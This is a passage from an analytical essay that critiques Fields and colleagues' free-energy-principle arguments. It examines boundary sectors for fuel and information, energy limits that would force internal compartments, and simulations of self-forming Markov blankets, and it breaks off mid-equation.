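A sector is the subset of boundary bits that one reference frame acts on. In the 2021 paper, a system that observes and remembers has three sectors: one for the part of the environment it observes, one for its memory, and the rest of the boundary, which it does not read. The unread sector supplies free energy to the other two and takes away their waste heat. The paper defines a "nontrivial agent" as a system whose internal dynamics divide its boundary this way. A system that treats all its boundary bits alike is a trivial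 agent, which corresponds to something inert.

### The argument in five steps

Fields's reasoning from energy to separate sectors runs as follows.

1. Swapping the bits on a boundary does not change the interaction between the system and its environment.
2. Irreversible computing costs thermodynamic free energy.
3. All of that energy must cross the boundary.
4. If the energy crosses evenly, it disturbs what the system is trying to measure.
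5. A system therefore gains by using some bits for information and others for fuel.

In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer published a lower limit on the energy used in computing. Erasing one bit takes at least k_BT ln 2 of energy, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, this is about 3.0 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A resting person's 100 watts would be enough for about 3 × 10²² erasures a second at this minimum. But a system with a limited number of bits must eventually overwrite old observations to record new ones, so it cannot avoid using this energy altogether.

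A system's energy has to come across its boundary because a system in an isolated whole has no other source. In *The Free Energy Principle drives neuromorphic development*, Fields, Friston and colleagues (2022) derive this from the split of the whole into system and environment, and add that all the waste heat must leave across the same boundary.

Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith write the free energy that a reference frame Q uses as

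Ξ(Q) = f(n) × β × k_BT

Here n is the number of bits in the frame's sector. The function f(n) reflects how much of the computation is irreversible. It is never less than n, and it equals n when writing the final result is the only irreversible step. The factor β measures wastefulness, and its lowest value, ln 2, gives the Landauer minimum for each bit. They estimate that molecular switches powered by ATP or GTP, two of the cell's fuel molecules, typically use about ten times the minimum. Their estimate for contemporary semiconductors, close to the minimum, is too low, since switching a transistor in an ordinary chip takes roughly a thousand times the minimum or more.

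They argue that if β is the same across the sector, every bit has to supply an equal share, Ξ/n. Across its whole boundary, a wasteful system then extracts more energy from the environment with each measurement and releases more with each action. Separate sectors would confine most of this exchange to bits that the system doesn't need to read.

### An example with 64 bits

If the Landauer minimum is the unit of energy, an ideal system with a 64-bit boundary would need 64 units per cycle. A system whose switches use ten times the minimum energy would need 640 units, or about 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules at body temperature. Spread evenly, this is 10 units per bit, so each reading disturbs the environment with ten times the energy needed.

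Now suppose the system reads only 56 of the bits and takes in fuel through the other 8. The 56 information bits carry 1 unit each, so the fuel bits must supply the remaining 584 of the 640 units, or 73 each. The system now reads an eighth fewer bits, but uses a tenth of the energy to read each one.

The energy formula does not fix how many bits should go to fuel. A single fuel bit could carry 577 units and leave 63 bits for information. If no fuel bit could carry more than 19 units, half the boundary would have to go to fuel, since 32 × 19 + 32 × 1 = 640. The best division therefore depends on how concentrated the available fuel is in the environment.

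Memory takes up more of the boundary. In the simplest case, storing k complete records of a view that is m bits wide takes km + log₂ k bits, where the second term is for labels that distinguish the records. If the 56 bits in the example have to hold two such records as well as the current view, the view can be at most 18 bits wide. With four records, it can be at most 10. Protecting the records from noise also uses free energy, and enlarging the fuel sector to supply it narrows the view further. The alternatives are to record less often or in less detail.

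### Swapping bits does not spread the energy

The even spread of 10 units per bit is supposed to follow from the swap symmetry in the first step. Whether it does depends on what swapping means. The 2021 paper writes the interaction as a fixed energy multiplied by a weighted sum,

Σ α_i M_i

where M_i is +1 or −1 according to the value of bit i, and the weights α_i are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The measurements M_i commute, meaning that the system can make them in any order without affecting the result. Fields and his co-authors infer that the interaction is unchanged when bits are swapped.

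But bits that a system can read in any order may still have different weights. Suppose two bits have weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If the first is +1 and the second is −1, the weighted sum is 0.4. Swapping the two values changes the sum to −0.4, and so changes the interaction energy. The energy stays the same only if the weights are equal or if each weight moves with its bit. Moving the weights too merely renames the bits, and Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith do describe the swap as a permutation of labels. Renaming the bits has no physical effect, so it does not make their weights equal.

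The even load therefore comes from assuming equal weights and equal efficiency, neither of which follows from the symmetry. The 2021 paper itself lets the weights differ when it explains that a memory lasts only if the environment acts weakly on the memory bits. A boundary can thus carry energy unevenly before the system divides it into sectors. The later steps can still apply to a system with an even load, but the argument gives no reason to expect one in general.

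### Where the advantage comes from

Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith call separate sectors "advantageous" when the fuel sector carries far more energy per bit than the information sector. Fields, Albarracin and colleagues went further in 2025, writing that the need to obtain free energy divides the boundary in two. They compare one sector to a laptop's power supply and cooling system, while the other is for meaningful sensation and action.

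The reasoning supports only the weaker statement, because needing fuel does not by itself force a system to divide its boundary. Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith define an atomic system as one that a theorist can represent as running a single reference frame, and they prove that such a system obtains all its free energy through that frame. Their proof does not require the frame to have separate parts for fuel and information. The undivided 64-bit system also gets its 640 units, though its readings are noisier.

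An advantage changes a system only if some process acts on that advantage. In the paper's examples, engineers designed transistors with separate power inputs, and natural selection produced the separate sensory and digestive systems of animals. Neither design nor selection is part of the free energy principle. The clearest cases are the engineered ones. Fields, Friston and colleagues describe the rigid separation of power supply from data exchange in present computers as a critical difference between computers and organisms.

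A defender could reply that the principle itself supplies the pressure, because a system with less noisy readings predicts better and so has lower variational free energy. Fields, Friston and colleagues make a similar argument about the shapes of living things. They claim that a system will develop a neuron-like form if it meets three conditions, all of them additions to the principle: it can use its shape for computing, its environment is informative enough, and its free energy is limited at each location.

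Variational free energy is also a poor guide to whether a boundary should divide, because dividing it changes which bits count as observations. Sixty-four bits that a system cannot predict at all have a surprisal of 64 × ln 2, or about 44.4 nats. Fifty-six such bits have a surprisal of about 38.8 nats. A system would therefore lower its surprisal by about 5.5 nats just by no longer reading eight bits, whether or not it used them for fuel. Reading none would lower it further, which is the dark-room problem again. Showing that the division is worthwhile would require measuring, both with and without the division, how well the system predicts something that matters to it.

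The limited energy budget is a separate premise, which is easy to forget because variational and thermodynamic free energy share a name. According to *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025), Friston's early writings frequently conflated the two and confused many readers. The same paper does describe one case in which they are exactly connected. When a physical system relaxes towards thermal equilibrium, the divergence between its present distribution and the equilibrium one equals, in suitable units, the free energy it will lose as heat.

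In his 2019 monograph, Friston distinguished variational free energy, which belongs to a single particle, from thermodynamic free energy, which belongs to an ensemble of particles. He also calculated the heat that accompanies a change of three natural units of variational free energy, which corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1. At k_BT per unit, this is about 1.3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules at body temperature. This conversion gives the energy associated with an inference but does not limit how much energy a system can use for inference.

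Taking in fuel does not always disturb a measurement either. A leaf does not affect the sun by absorbing its light, so a plant could use the same light both for fuel and for sensing where the light comes from. A bacterium in a small drop of water does disturb its measurement, because it uses up the sugar it senses. Yet in *Escherichia coli*, the proteins that bring glucose into the cell also help steer the bacterium towards it. Natural selection has kept uptake and sensing together here, perhaps because the extra accuracy would not justify the resources needed for a second set of proteins. The formula for Ξ leaves out the resources needed to build and maintain separate sectors, which could outweigh the gain in a small cell.

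### A physical division or a way of describing one

The 2021 paper calls the breaking of swap symmetry "functional or semantic" rather than physical. Assigning bits to sectors changes neither the interaction between system and environment nor the total energy they exchange, and the environment cannot detect the sectors. This is hard to reconcile with the benefit that Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith describe. In the 64-bit example, the load on each information bit falls from 10 units to 1, while the load on each fuel bit rises from 10 to 73. These changes would alter the effect on an environment that exchanges energy through those bits. Either the loads change, and the division is physical and detectable, or they don't, and the system disturbs its environment as much as before.

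One solution is to assume that the loads were uneven from the start. Some bits carry 73 units and others carry 1 because the environment contains concentrated sources of energy, such as sugar or sunlight. The system then divides the boundary by how it uses the bits, drawing power from those with high loads and reading those with low loads. Its internal dynamics differ physically from those of an undivided system, while the interaction at the boundary stays the same. This interpretation fits the observation by Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith that organisms exploit parts of their environment with above-average energy density. But it changes the argument, because the system now gains by ignoring noisy bits rather than by disturbing its surroundings less, and it can do so only where the environment is already uneven.

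Like the classical theory, the definition of a nontrivial agent gives an observer no way to count a fish as a thing without also counting the cubic metre of sea beside it. Even if the fish divides its boundary and the water does not, a biologist who observes the fish is part of its environment, and the environment cannot detect the division. Dissection would not help within this formalism, because it replaces the fish with smaller systems that have boundaries of their own. Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith accept that an external observer cannot determine which reference frames a system implements, and that representing the system as atomic or composite is a theoretical choice. An experiment can show that an animal's eyes and gut do different jobs, but it therefore cannot settle whether the animal has separate sectors in their sense.

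### Warm and large systems

Fields and his co-authors present the quantum version as independent of scale. Landauer's bound is compatible with this, since it applies to any system with a temperature. The 2021 paper estimates that recording a bit with the minimum energy takes a few tens of femtoseconds at body temperature. It contrasts this with the gamma rhythm of the mammalian cortex, a fast electrical oscillation that would sample the environment every 10 to 20 milliseconds. That interval is hundreds of billions of times longer, and the surroundings act on the brain throughout it.

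The requirement that system and environment stay unentangled is harder to meet. Large, warm objects rapidly become entangled with the air, light and water around them, which is how physicists usually explain why such objects show no obvious quantum effects. A cell in warm water constantly becomes entangled with the water, so by the strict criterion the two would not be distinct, even though they are easy to tell apart under a microscope. The approximation in the 2021 paper covers weak interactions over short periods, and may well not cover a cell that lives for days in contact with water. The cell stays distinct for days as a pattern in coarse quantities, such as concentrations and the positions of large molecules. Applying the formalism to cells would require a further argument that these quantities behave like the separate quantum states in the theory.

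The 2021 paper suggests that its quantum claims could be tested with well-designed experiments, which might find large biological systems violating Bell's inequality under ordinary conditions. Bell's inequality is a limit on correlations that unentangled systems always obey. A violation would be a remarkable discovery about organisms, but it wouldn't show that they divide their boundaries to save energy.

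The energy argument may not need quantum theory. The arithmetic of the 64 bits would be the same for 64 wires, and engineers keep power lines away from signal lines to prevent interference. Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith maintain that the symmetry breaking which separates fuel from information has "no natural classical formulation", but a classical version of the argument could do without the symmetry. It would start with a limited number of channels and a measured amount of interference between fuel and signal in each. This version would apply only to systems with such interference, but biologists could test it by checking whether organisms separate fuel from signal more often where sharing a channel reduces accuracy more.

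## From a divided boundary to separate internal compartments

A system that takes in fuel at one part of its boundary and information at another may still be undivided inside, as a one-room cottage can have both a door and a coal hatch. Fields therefore needs a further argument to conclude that such a system is divided inside. Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith outline two. One concerns measurements that a system cannot make together under quantum theory, and the other concerns measurements that it lacks the energy to make together. A search of titles found no published reply to Fields's 2024 article, though a fuller search might find one. Fields has not had the chance to answer the objections that follow, so they are untested.

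### Measurements that do not commute

Measurements of an electron's vertical and horizontal spin do not commute, meaning that their order affects the results. If a physicist measures the vertical spin and gets "up", repeating the measurement immediately gives "up" again. But if the physicist measures the horizontal spin in between, the second vertical measurement gives "up" only half the time.

Quantum theory represents each measurement by a table of numbers. The vertical measurement V has the rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), and the horizontal measurement H has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Multiplying them in the two possible orders gives

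VH = (0, 1), (−1, 0)
HV = (0, −1), (1, 0)

The products have opposite signs, so V and H do not commute.

Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith represent a reference frame as a network of operations in which every path between two points gives the same result. Two frames that do not commute cannot form one network of this kind, so no single process can carry out both at once. They conclude that a system with both frames must have two parts separated by a boundary. Each part's environment includes the other part as well as everything outside the system.

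However, measurements of different bits always commute. A physicist can measure one electron's spin vertically and another's horizontally in either order and get the same results. Two frames can fail to commute only if they act on some of the same bits, and dividing the system does not help in that case, because neither one part nor two can measure a single electron's spin along both directions at once. If each part measures different bits, the measurements commute, and an undivided system could have made both.

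A defender might say the conflict arises inside the system, where two computations could need the same machinery. That is plausible for an organism, but a classical machine can have the same conflict, so quantum theory adds nothing to the argument.

A system could also make incompatible measurements one at a time. A physicist can rotate one detector by 90 degrees between measurements, and Fields, Albarracin and colleagues allow a system to swap one frame for another on the same sector. Incompatible measurements therefore require separate parts only if switching between them also requires separate parts.

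### Measurements that a system cannot afford together

The energy argument is meant to show that taking turns does require separate parts. In the earlier example, a wasteful system spent 10 units of energy on each of its 64 boundary bits. Suppose it reads them with two frames of 32 bits each. Running both frames takes 640 units per cycle. If the supply falls to 400 units, the system can run either frame, which takes 320, but not both.

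Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith infer that a system short of energy must use its frames in sequence, under a control system that sends energy to one frame at a time. They add that directing energy to one frame requires "walling it off" from any others that might compete for that energy. Such a system therefore ends up with one component for each frame it uses in turn, even if the frames commute and could have formed a single larger frame.

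Each step has alternatives. The system in the example could run both frames at a lower resolution, reading 20 bits with each for exactly 400 units. If it can store energy, it could run both at full resolution in five cycles out of every eight. The best option depends on how useful a coarse or occasional reading is, which the principle does not determine.

Processes can also take turns without a physical barrier between them. *Escherichia coli* bacteria that find both glucose and lactose generally use the glucose first, and make large amounts of the enzymes for lactose only when the glucose runs low. Both sets of enzymes work in the same cytoplasm, and a genetic switch keeps the lactose enzymes scarce until the cell needs them. Fields could reply that his boundaries are in a state space, so a switch that isolates one process from another counts as a boundary. But then a cell without organelles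 already has compartments in his sense, and the argument no longer explains why other cells have organelles.

Fields, Albarracin and colleagues restate the argument by saying that energy limits can make commuting frames "effectively noncommutative". They reason that non-commuting frames can exchange information only in classical form, as definite bits, so there must be a boundary between them to hold the bits. Yet a shortage of energy does not change whether two measurements commute. Commuting measurements give the same results in either order, provided that the environment stays the same in between.

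A shortage does create a need for memory, because a system that takes two readings at different times must store the first to compare it with the second. In the quantum version of the principle, definite records exist only on boundaries, but Fields, Albarracin and colleagues let a system keep them on its outer boundary as well as on an internal one. The need for memory therefore does not force the inside to divide.

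Internal boundaries also use energy, as they acknowledge, because the parts have to write bits to communicate. Suppose the two halves of the example system share an internal boundary of 8 bits, and each half writes all 8 once per cycle. At 10 units per bit, this takes 160 of the 400 units. The remaining 240 would be enough to read only 24 bits, compared with 40 in the undivided system at low resolution. A more efficient system would lose less, but the division still has to bring some benefit to make up for the energy it uses.

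Better predictions might provide that benefit. Sengupta, Stemmler and Friston (2013), in *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System*, argued that lowering variational free energy also reduces the metabolic energy needed to represent the world. Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith explain that accurate predictions let a system avoid changes of state that use a lot of energy. This gives a reason to expect efficient systems to predict well. The division claim also requires evidence that a divided system predicts better than an undivided one with the same supply, by enough to offset the resources the internal boundary uses.

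### Two theorems about energy and parts

Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith prove two theorems that connect a system's parts with its energy supply. They call a system atomic if a theorist represents it with a single reference frame, and composite otherwise. Both theorems concern atomic systems.

The first result is that an atomic system gets all its energy through its one frame. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because that frame acts on the whole boundary. The result is mainly useful for giving a lowest level of description. Without one, a theorist could keep dividing parts into smaller parts, each with its own boundary and energy supply, and never finish explaining where the energy comes from.

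Under the second theorem, only composite systems can control their flows of thermodynamic free energy. The proof relies on the earlier formula for the energy a frame uses. For the frame to be a definite computation, the number of bits, the irreversibility, the efficiency and the temperature must all have definite values, which leaves an atomic system nothing to adjust.

They trace this result to a more general limit. Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024), in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, proved that adding a monitoring or controlling component to a system cannot give it a complete representation of itself. The picture of N boundary bits suggests why, since a full record of the boundary would take N bits and the system has no others to store it in. But a controller rarely needs a full record. A thermostat regulates a house's heating from one temperature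 reading, so the limit on complete self-representation does not by itself rule out control.

The enzyme phosphofructokinase shows how much the second theorem depends on the definition of an atomic system. It helps cells break down sugar to make ATP, their main fuel molecule, and it slows down when ATP is plentiful because ATP binds to a regulatory site on it. A biochemist could describe the enzyme either as a single component that controls a flow of energy, which the theorem forbids, or as a catalyst joined to a sensor, which the theorem allows. Because the definition leaves this choice open, no enzyme could be a counterexample. The theorem works better as a rule that modellers must describe at least two parts if they want to describe control.

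The second theorem is not the converse of Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith's claim that taking turns requires parts, though they present it as one. In both statements, control implies parts. Neither implies that a system with parts will control anything, and a piece of granite has many separate grains that control nothing. More importantly for the division claim, neither implies that a system short of energy will acquire control, since it may stop working instead, as a starving animal does.

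### A component that allots energy

Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith argue that if a system's energy supply changes slowly compared with its other inputs, natural selection will favour a control component that allots energy to the rest of the system. This controller can supply several components at once, and its boundary has a separate sector for each of them and another for its own fuel and waste heat. They assume that the top controller in a hierarchy is atomic, so by the second theorem it cannot manage its own energy supply.

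The controller has its own boundary, so the free energy principle applies to it separately. It will become better at predicting its own surroundings, which include the other components, but this need not help the system as a whole. Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith claim that the controller's goal is compatible with the whole system's only if the controller supplies all of the other components' energy and they supply all of its information about the outside world. If the components could get energy elsewhere, the controller could not stop them from competing or blocking one another. If the controller could observe the world directly, it would improve its own access to the world instead of the system's.

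The controller can learn only how its current allotments relate to the energy it receives later, much as a finance director who sets every department's budget might hear about customers only from the departments. Suppose the controller divides its supply between a component that finds food and one that explores. Finding food brings in energy the next day, while exploring brings in nothing for three weeks and then reveals a new energy source. Until then, the controller cannot distinguish exploration from waste. It will keep supplying the exploring component only if its model links allotments to returns three weeks later.

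Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith welcome this bias towards energy because it keeps the system out of the dark room. They mention as exceptions animals that breed once and die, which put reproduction ahead of their energy supply. Pacific salmon stop eating and use up their bodies to breed, and natural selection has favoured this because it leaves more offspring. This is awkward for the argument, since selection is supposed to explain why the controller exists, yet a controller that acted only to secure future energy would prevent this behaviour.

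Fields, Albarracin and colleagues relaxed the design in 2025. Each frame now reports how much energy it is using, and the distribution system monitors the available supply. Some frames, such as those that sense the body's internal condition, can receive energy even when the controller would restrict them. The new design is more realistic, but it gives up the strict arrangement that the 2024 paper called the only one that works.

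The evidence for such a controller is thin. Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith cite functional MRI as "striking evidence" that attention directs energy. Functional MRI locates active brain regions from changes in blood oxygen. Blood supply does rise where nerve cells become more active, but these cells and their neighbours cause much of the increase locally, by signalling to nearby blood vessels. The scans therefore do not show that a central component allots the energy.

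No organelle in an animal cell fits the description either. Mitochondria make most of the ATP in most animal cells, but reactions in the cytoplasm also make some, and ATP diffuses to whatever molecules bind it. Many enzymes, such as phosphofructokinase, regulate the cell's energy. Cells are the clearest example of a compartmentalised system, so we would expect them to have the controller if compartments depended on it.

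### Branching structure from limited energy

Two years before the 2024 papers, Fields, Friston and colleagues derived a different kind of structure from a shortage of energy. In their paper on neuromorphic (neuron-like) development, they call an environment informative if it makes the boundary's state vary from place to place, and energy limited if there is only enough for a few cycles of irreversible computing per bit of information.

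Recording an observation uses energy, so the system does best to record only what helps it predict. It should therefore read clusters of bits that carry information about one another and ignore the rest. It would then combine the clusters' outputs at a higher level and repeat this at further levels, each giving a coarser summary.

Summarising inputs in groups can make a predictive model much smaller. A table that gives a separate prediction for every combination of 16 yes/no inputs has 65,536 entries. If the system instead divides the inputs into four groups of four and summarises each group with one yes/no answer, it needs four tables of 16 entries and another table of 16 to combine the answers, for a total of 80 entries. The summaries discard detail, so the scheme is worthwhile only if the higher level gains at least as much predictive power as the lower level loses.

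Fields, Friston and colleagues compare the process to tomography, in which a medical scanner reconstructs an organ from images of separate slices. Their main biological example is the nerve cell. Its branching input fibres, or dendrites, collect signals at many places and combine them where the branches meet, in ways that can resemble logical operations such as AND. They extend the result to systems of every size, from signalling pathways inside cells to the internet.

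This specialised structure does not need internal walls. The frames in the hierarchy must all commute, and commuting frames combine into one larger frame. By the 2024 definition, a system that runs only this larger frame is atomic. A nerve cell's dendrites likewise share one outer membrane and a continuous interior. A shortage of energy thus leads to a branched but undivided system in the 2022 paper and to separate components in the 2024 one. The difference seems to come from the kind of shortage. A limit at each location favours spreading the work out, while a limit on the total supply favours taking turns. Real organisms may face both, and the theory gives no way to predict which will dominate.

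The 2022 paper also contains a more promising argument for internal boundaries that does not depend on quantum theory. In the mammalian visual system, largely separate pathways process what an object is and where it is. Fields, Friston and colleagues explain this separation by the statistics of the world, because knowing what an object is does not reveal where it is. For 10 objects and 10 places, a model of every combination needs 99 independent probabilities, while separate models of object and place need 9 each, or 18 in total. The simpler model is just as accurate if object and place are independent. But if half the objects occur only in half the places and the others only in the remaining places, the simpler model assigns half its probability to combinations that never occur.

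On this argument, a system that models its world efficiently keeps some internal variables separate because the external things they correspond to are independent of each other. This would favour division even when energy is plentiful. But the argument applies only to systems under pressure to model their surroundings, and variables can be kept separate without occupying different compartments in space. Fields, Friston and colleagues mention organelles as another example of internal isolation, and offer the general idea as a conjecture.

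### Whether compartments are discovered or chosen

Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith accept that representing a system as atomic or composite is a theoretical choice. If so, the compartments in their argument may be features of the description rather than of the system.

The argument starts from a standard account of physical computation, in which an observer maps physical states to the terms of the computation. The map is acceptable if running the process and translating its final state gives the same answer as translating its initial state and then doing the computation. More than one map can pass this test. Consider an electronic gate whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high. If high stands for 1, the gate computes AND, because it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high stands for 0, the same gate computes OR, because it gives 0 only when both inputs are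 0. No measurement of the gate can determine which of the two it "really" computes.

However, the choice of map does not change the number of gates. An engineer can count them by tracing the wires and cutting one to see what stops working. It is therefore possible to discover a system's physical parts even when their functions are partly a matter of convention.

The problem with the energy argument is that the number of compartments depends on the number of frames, which can vary with how a theorist describes the system. Suppose a system makes three measurements, and the first two commute with each other but not with the third. A theorist who combines the first two into one frame needs two components, while one who describes the system as making all three in turn needs three. Similarly, a neuroscientist may treat a nerve cell as an indivisible part of a brain while a cell biologist treats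 it as a composite of many parts, and both descriptions can be correct.

A theorist who uses entanglement to define the boundaries must still choose how to divide the system into parts before asking whether those parts are distinct. A quantum system's state space can be divided in many ways, and a state that is entangled under one division may be unentangled under another.

The argument therefore supports a conclusion about models more firmly than one about organisms. If we describe a system as making separate measurements in turn and controlling the energy for each, we must also describe it as having parts. Showing that a shortage of energy creates physical compartments would require a test that does not depend on the choice of frames. For example, a biologist could disturb one region of a cell and measure how much the rest changes, then repeat the experiment at different levels of energy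 supply.

### Other explanations of compartments in cells

Biologists already explain cell compartments without the free energy principle. Membranes form because lipid molecules have one end that attracts water and another that repels it. In water, many lipids gather into sheets that close up into bubbles, which requires neither an energy shortage nor measurement. Chemistry also explains why some compartments have to be closed. A mitochondrion makes most of its ATP by letting protons flow back across its inner membrane, and a leaky membrane would reduce the difference in concentration that drives this flow.

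Some compartments have no membrane. The nucleolus, where the cell begins to assemble its protein-making machinery, is a droplet of protein and RNA inside the nucleus. Droplets like this form by phase separation, as oil separates from vinegar, when certain molecules become concentrated enough. Biologists can test this explanation by changing the temperature, the salt concentration or the amount of a protein.

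Natural selection explains which possible compartments lasted. Lysosomes, for example, keep digestive enzymes away from molecules the enzymes would destroy. The history of mitochondria is especially hard to reconcile with the division claim, because they arose when two systems joined. They descend from bacteria that came to live inside another cell more than a billion years ago, and they still have some DNA of their own.

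The division claim fits some other cases better. Animal cells make most of their fatty acids in the cytoplasm and break most of them down in mitochondria. Doing both in one place would risk wasting energy on making molecules and then destroying them, so the energy argument would lead us to expect this sort of separation. But *E. coli* does both in a single compartment and limits the waste by regulating its enzymes. The argument does not predict when a cell will use separate compartments and when it will rely on enzyme regulation.

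Evidence about scarcity is mixed too. When yeast cells starve, many of their enzymes gather into new clusters, which looks like division under a shortage of energy. Phase separation explains this more specifically, because a starving cell becomes more acidic inside and the acidity makes some proteins clump together. Starving yeast also digest some of their organelles for raw materials. *Pelagibacter* bacteria have evolved to live in some of the most nutrient-poor water in the ocean, and they are among the smallest and simplest free-living cells. Fields could answer that such cells make few competing measurements, so they have little to separate. The prediction then also depends on the number of competing measurements, which someone would have to estimate independently.

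Critics have raised a similar worry about the free energy principle in general. In *Between pebbles and organisms*, Van Es and Kirchhoff discuss the concern that a principle covering both pebbles and organisms may capture nothing specific to life. Chollat-Namya and Montévil question whether minimising entropy can account for open-ended changes in an organism's organisation. They point to the brain on psychedelic drugs, where a rise in entropy leads to reorganisation. They do not discuss Fields's argument, but acquiring an organelle is also a change of organisation, so their doubt bears on the division claim.

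Defenders can reply that the principle is compatible with these explanations. Fields, Friston and colleagues note that many writers treat natural selection as a way of minimising variational free energy, with each lineage acting as a model that its environment tests. On that view, selection and chemistry produce the division, and the principle explains why it happens in so many different materials. But such an explanation should add something to a list of the mechanisms. If selection favours a compartment because it leads to more offspring, calling the process free energy minimisation does not yet give us a new prediction.

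A new prediction would be that, at a given energy supply, systems with more competing measurements have more parts, whatever their chemistry or ancestry. The relation should hold for cells, nervous systems and artificial materials. The closest Fields, Goldstein and Sandved-Smith come to such a rule is one component for each frame that a system uses in turn. Testing it would require counting the frames without first looking at the components, but they say no outside observer can determine what the frames are.

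## What simulations of self-forming boundaries show

In a simulation, the programmer writes every rule and can inspect every part, so nobody has to guess at hidden reference frames from outside. Simulations are therefore a good way to test the formation claim, that systems obeying the free energy principle build and repair their boundaries. If a boundary appears when the rules do not mention one, the rules were enough to produce it. This doesn't show that minimising free energy contributed, or rule out that the programmer supplied the boundary in some other form.

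### A soup of 128 particles

Friston supported his 2013 argument by simulating what he called a primordial soup of 128 particles, which he likened to large molecules. Each particle has a position, a velocity and three quantities that stand for its chemical or electrical state. These three quantities follow the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos, and any other particle within one unit of distance also influences them. Particles repel each other strongly at close range, and those with similar chemical states also attract each other, though less strongly. Friction slows the particles, a force draws them all towards the centre, and random noise disturbs them. Friston also stopped a randomly chosen third of the particles from influencing the chemistry of the others.

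At some settings the simulated particles behaved like a gas or a crystal. At most settings they flew apart, fell back and settled into a jostling cluster. To find a blanket in this cluster, Friston ran the simulation for 2,048 seconds of simulated time and recorded which particles had influenced which during the last 256. He then linked each particle to those it influenced, those that influenced it, and those that shared a target with it. Using a standard calculation, he scored the particles by how densely these links connected them. He labelled the eight highest-scoring particles internal and the other particles linked to them the blanket. The blanket contained 38 particles, and the remaining 82 were external.

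The result looks a little like a cell. The internal particles sit close together, surrounded by active particles that support the sensory particles further out. The particles that could not influence others ended up at the edge of the soup. The cluster formed by itself, but the method of analysis determined its boundary. Friston had fixed the number of internal particles at eight, so the procedure would have identified internal particles in any cluster. Because particles influence only their near neighbours, the particles linked to those eight were bound to lie around them.

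Friston next tested whether the internal particles carried information about the external ones. He summarised the chemistry of the eight internal particles over the last 512 seconds and used the summary to predict how each external particle moved. For comparison, he repeated the analysis with the external movements reversed in time, which destroys any real link. Five of the 82 external particles were more predictable than any of them were in the reversed analysis, and the most predictable was the one farthest from the internal particles.

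Friston put the probability of this happening by chance at 0.00052. That figure treats the highest reversed score as a fixed threshold, although that score also varies by chance. If real and reversed scores came from the same distribution, the five highest of all 164 would all be real about 3 per cent of the time. Even this estimate assumes that the particles move independently, which they don't. The comparison also doesn't test for a blanket, because Friston measured what can be inferred from the internal particles when the blanket is unknown, and any two parts of a jostling cluster may carry some information about each other.

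Friston's last test bears more directly on maintenance. He stopped the internal, sensory or active particles from influencing their neighbours' chemistry and ran the simulation for another 512 seconds. The intact cluster kept its arrangement, but disabling any of the three groups made it fall apart. Its cohesion therefore depends on continuing activity, unlike a pebble's, because particles attract each other only while their chemical states agree, and the states agree only while the particles influence one another. Friston did not test repair, which would have required damaging the cluster and then giving it a chance to recover.

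Nothing in the soup's equations calculates or lowers free energy, which fits Friston's claim that such systems only appear to minimise it. The simulation shows that attraction and repulsion can form a cluster and hold it together, and a theorist may then describe that cluster in the principle's terms. It gives no reason to think the principle contributed anything beyond those forces. Friston wrote that the work did not address the conditions under which such blankets emerge.

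### Cells that expect to belong to a blanket

Palacios, Razi and colleagues (2020), in *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, wrote free energy into the equations. Their first simulation has 16 "cells" on a flat surface, each with a blanket of its own from the start. A cell can move and release three chemical signals that fade with distance. Every cell has the same prior beliefs, meaning built-in assumptions about its situation. It assumes that it is one of three types, internal, active or sensory, and that each type releases a different signal. It also assumes that each type senses only certain signals:

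| Type of cell | Internal signal | Active signal | Sensory signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | yes | yes | no |
| Active | yes | yes | yes |
| Sensory | no | yes | yes |

Each simulated cell started without information about its type. It inferred its type from what it sensed, then moved and released signals to bring what it sensed closer to what a cell of that type should sense. The cells arranged themselves with one internal cell in the middle, active cells around it and sensory cells on the outside. Nobody had specified this layout or the number of cells of each type, whereas in earlier work Friston and others had given simulated cells a target shape.

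The second simulation adds a level by representing 256 cells in 16 groups of 16. Each cell has beliefs about its type within its group and about its group's type within the whole. To save computing time, Palacios and colleagues simulated the cells of only one group and assumed that the other 15 groups behaved like it on average. Most cells settled on their own type after the first time step. They took much longer to agree that their group was of the active type, and one cell remained uncertain until the last step. The groups then formed a larger blanket in the same layered pattern. Free energy fell throughout, as expected, since each cell's equations push its own free energy down.

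The simulation starts with the blanket as a pattern of signalling and turns it into an arrangement in space. The two "no" entries in the table mean that internal and sensory cells do not communicate directly, which is the separation a blanket requires. Since signals fade with distance, cells that expect not to sense each other move apart, and active cells end up between them. The table does not determine whether internal or sensory cells end up at the centre, because swapping those two names leaves it unchanged. Something else in the set-up, perhaps the starting values, must determine that.

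According to Palacios and colleagues, the ensemble also has no external states, so the simulation cannot show that the blanket of outer cells screens the inner cell from an environment.

The paper describes the prior beliefs as "carefully crafted", assumes that natural selection would supply them, and says that groups minimising free energy will not generally form such hierarchies. It presents the comparison with biological cells as an analogy. In the one-level simulation, small random changes to the starting positions did not affect the outcome, but changing how fast signals faded or how readily cells moved did. Starting the system too far from its final arrangement could prevent a bounded structure from forming at all, whereas an organism that repairs a wound has to recover from that kind of displacement.

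### The control run that is missing

One obvious control would replace free-energy minimisation with ordinary attraction and repulsion. A small example shows why the choice of force matters. Suppose a cell expects a signal of strength 0.5 from a fixed neighbour, and the signal's actual strength at distance *r* is e^(−*r*). Let its free energy be half the squared error:

F = ½(e^(−*r*) − 0.5)²

If the cell moves so as to reduce F as steeply as possible, the distance changes at the rate

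d*r*/dt = e^(−*r*)(e^(−*r*) − 0.5)

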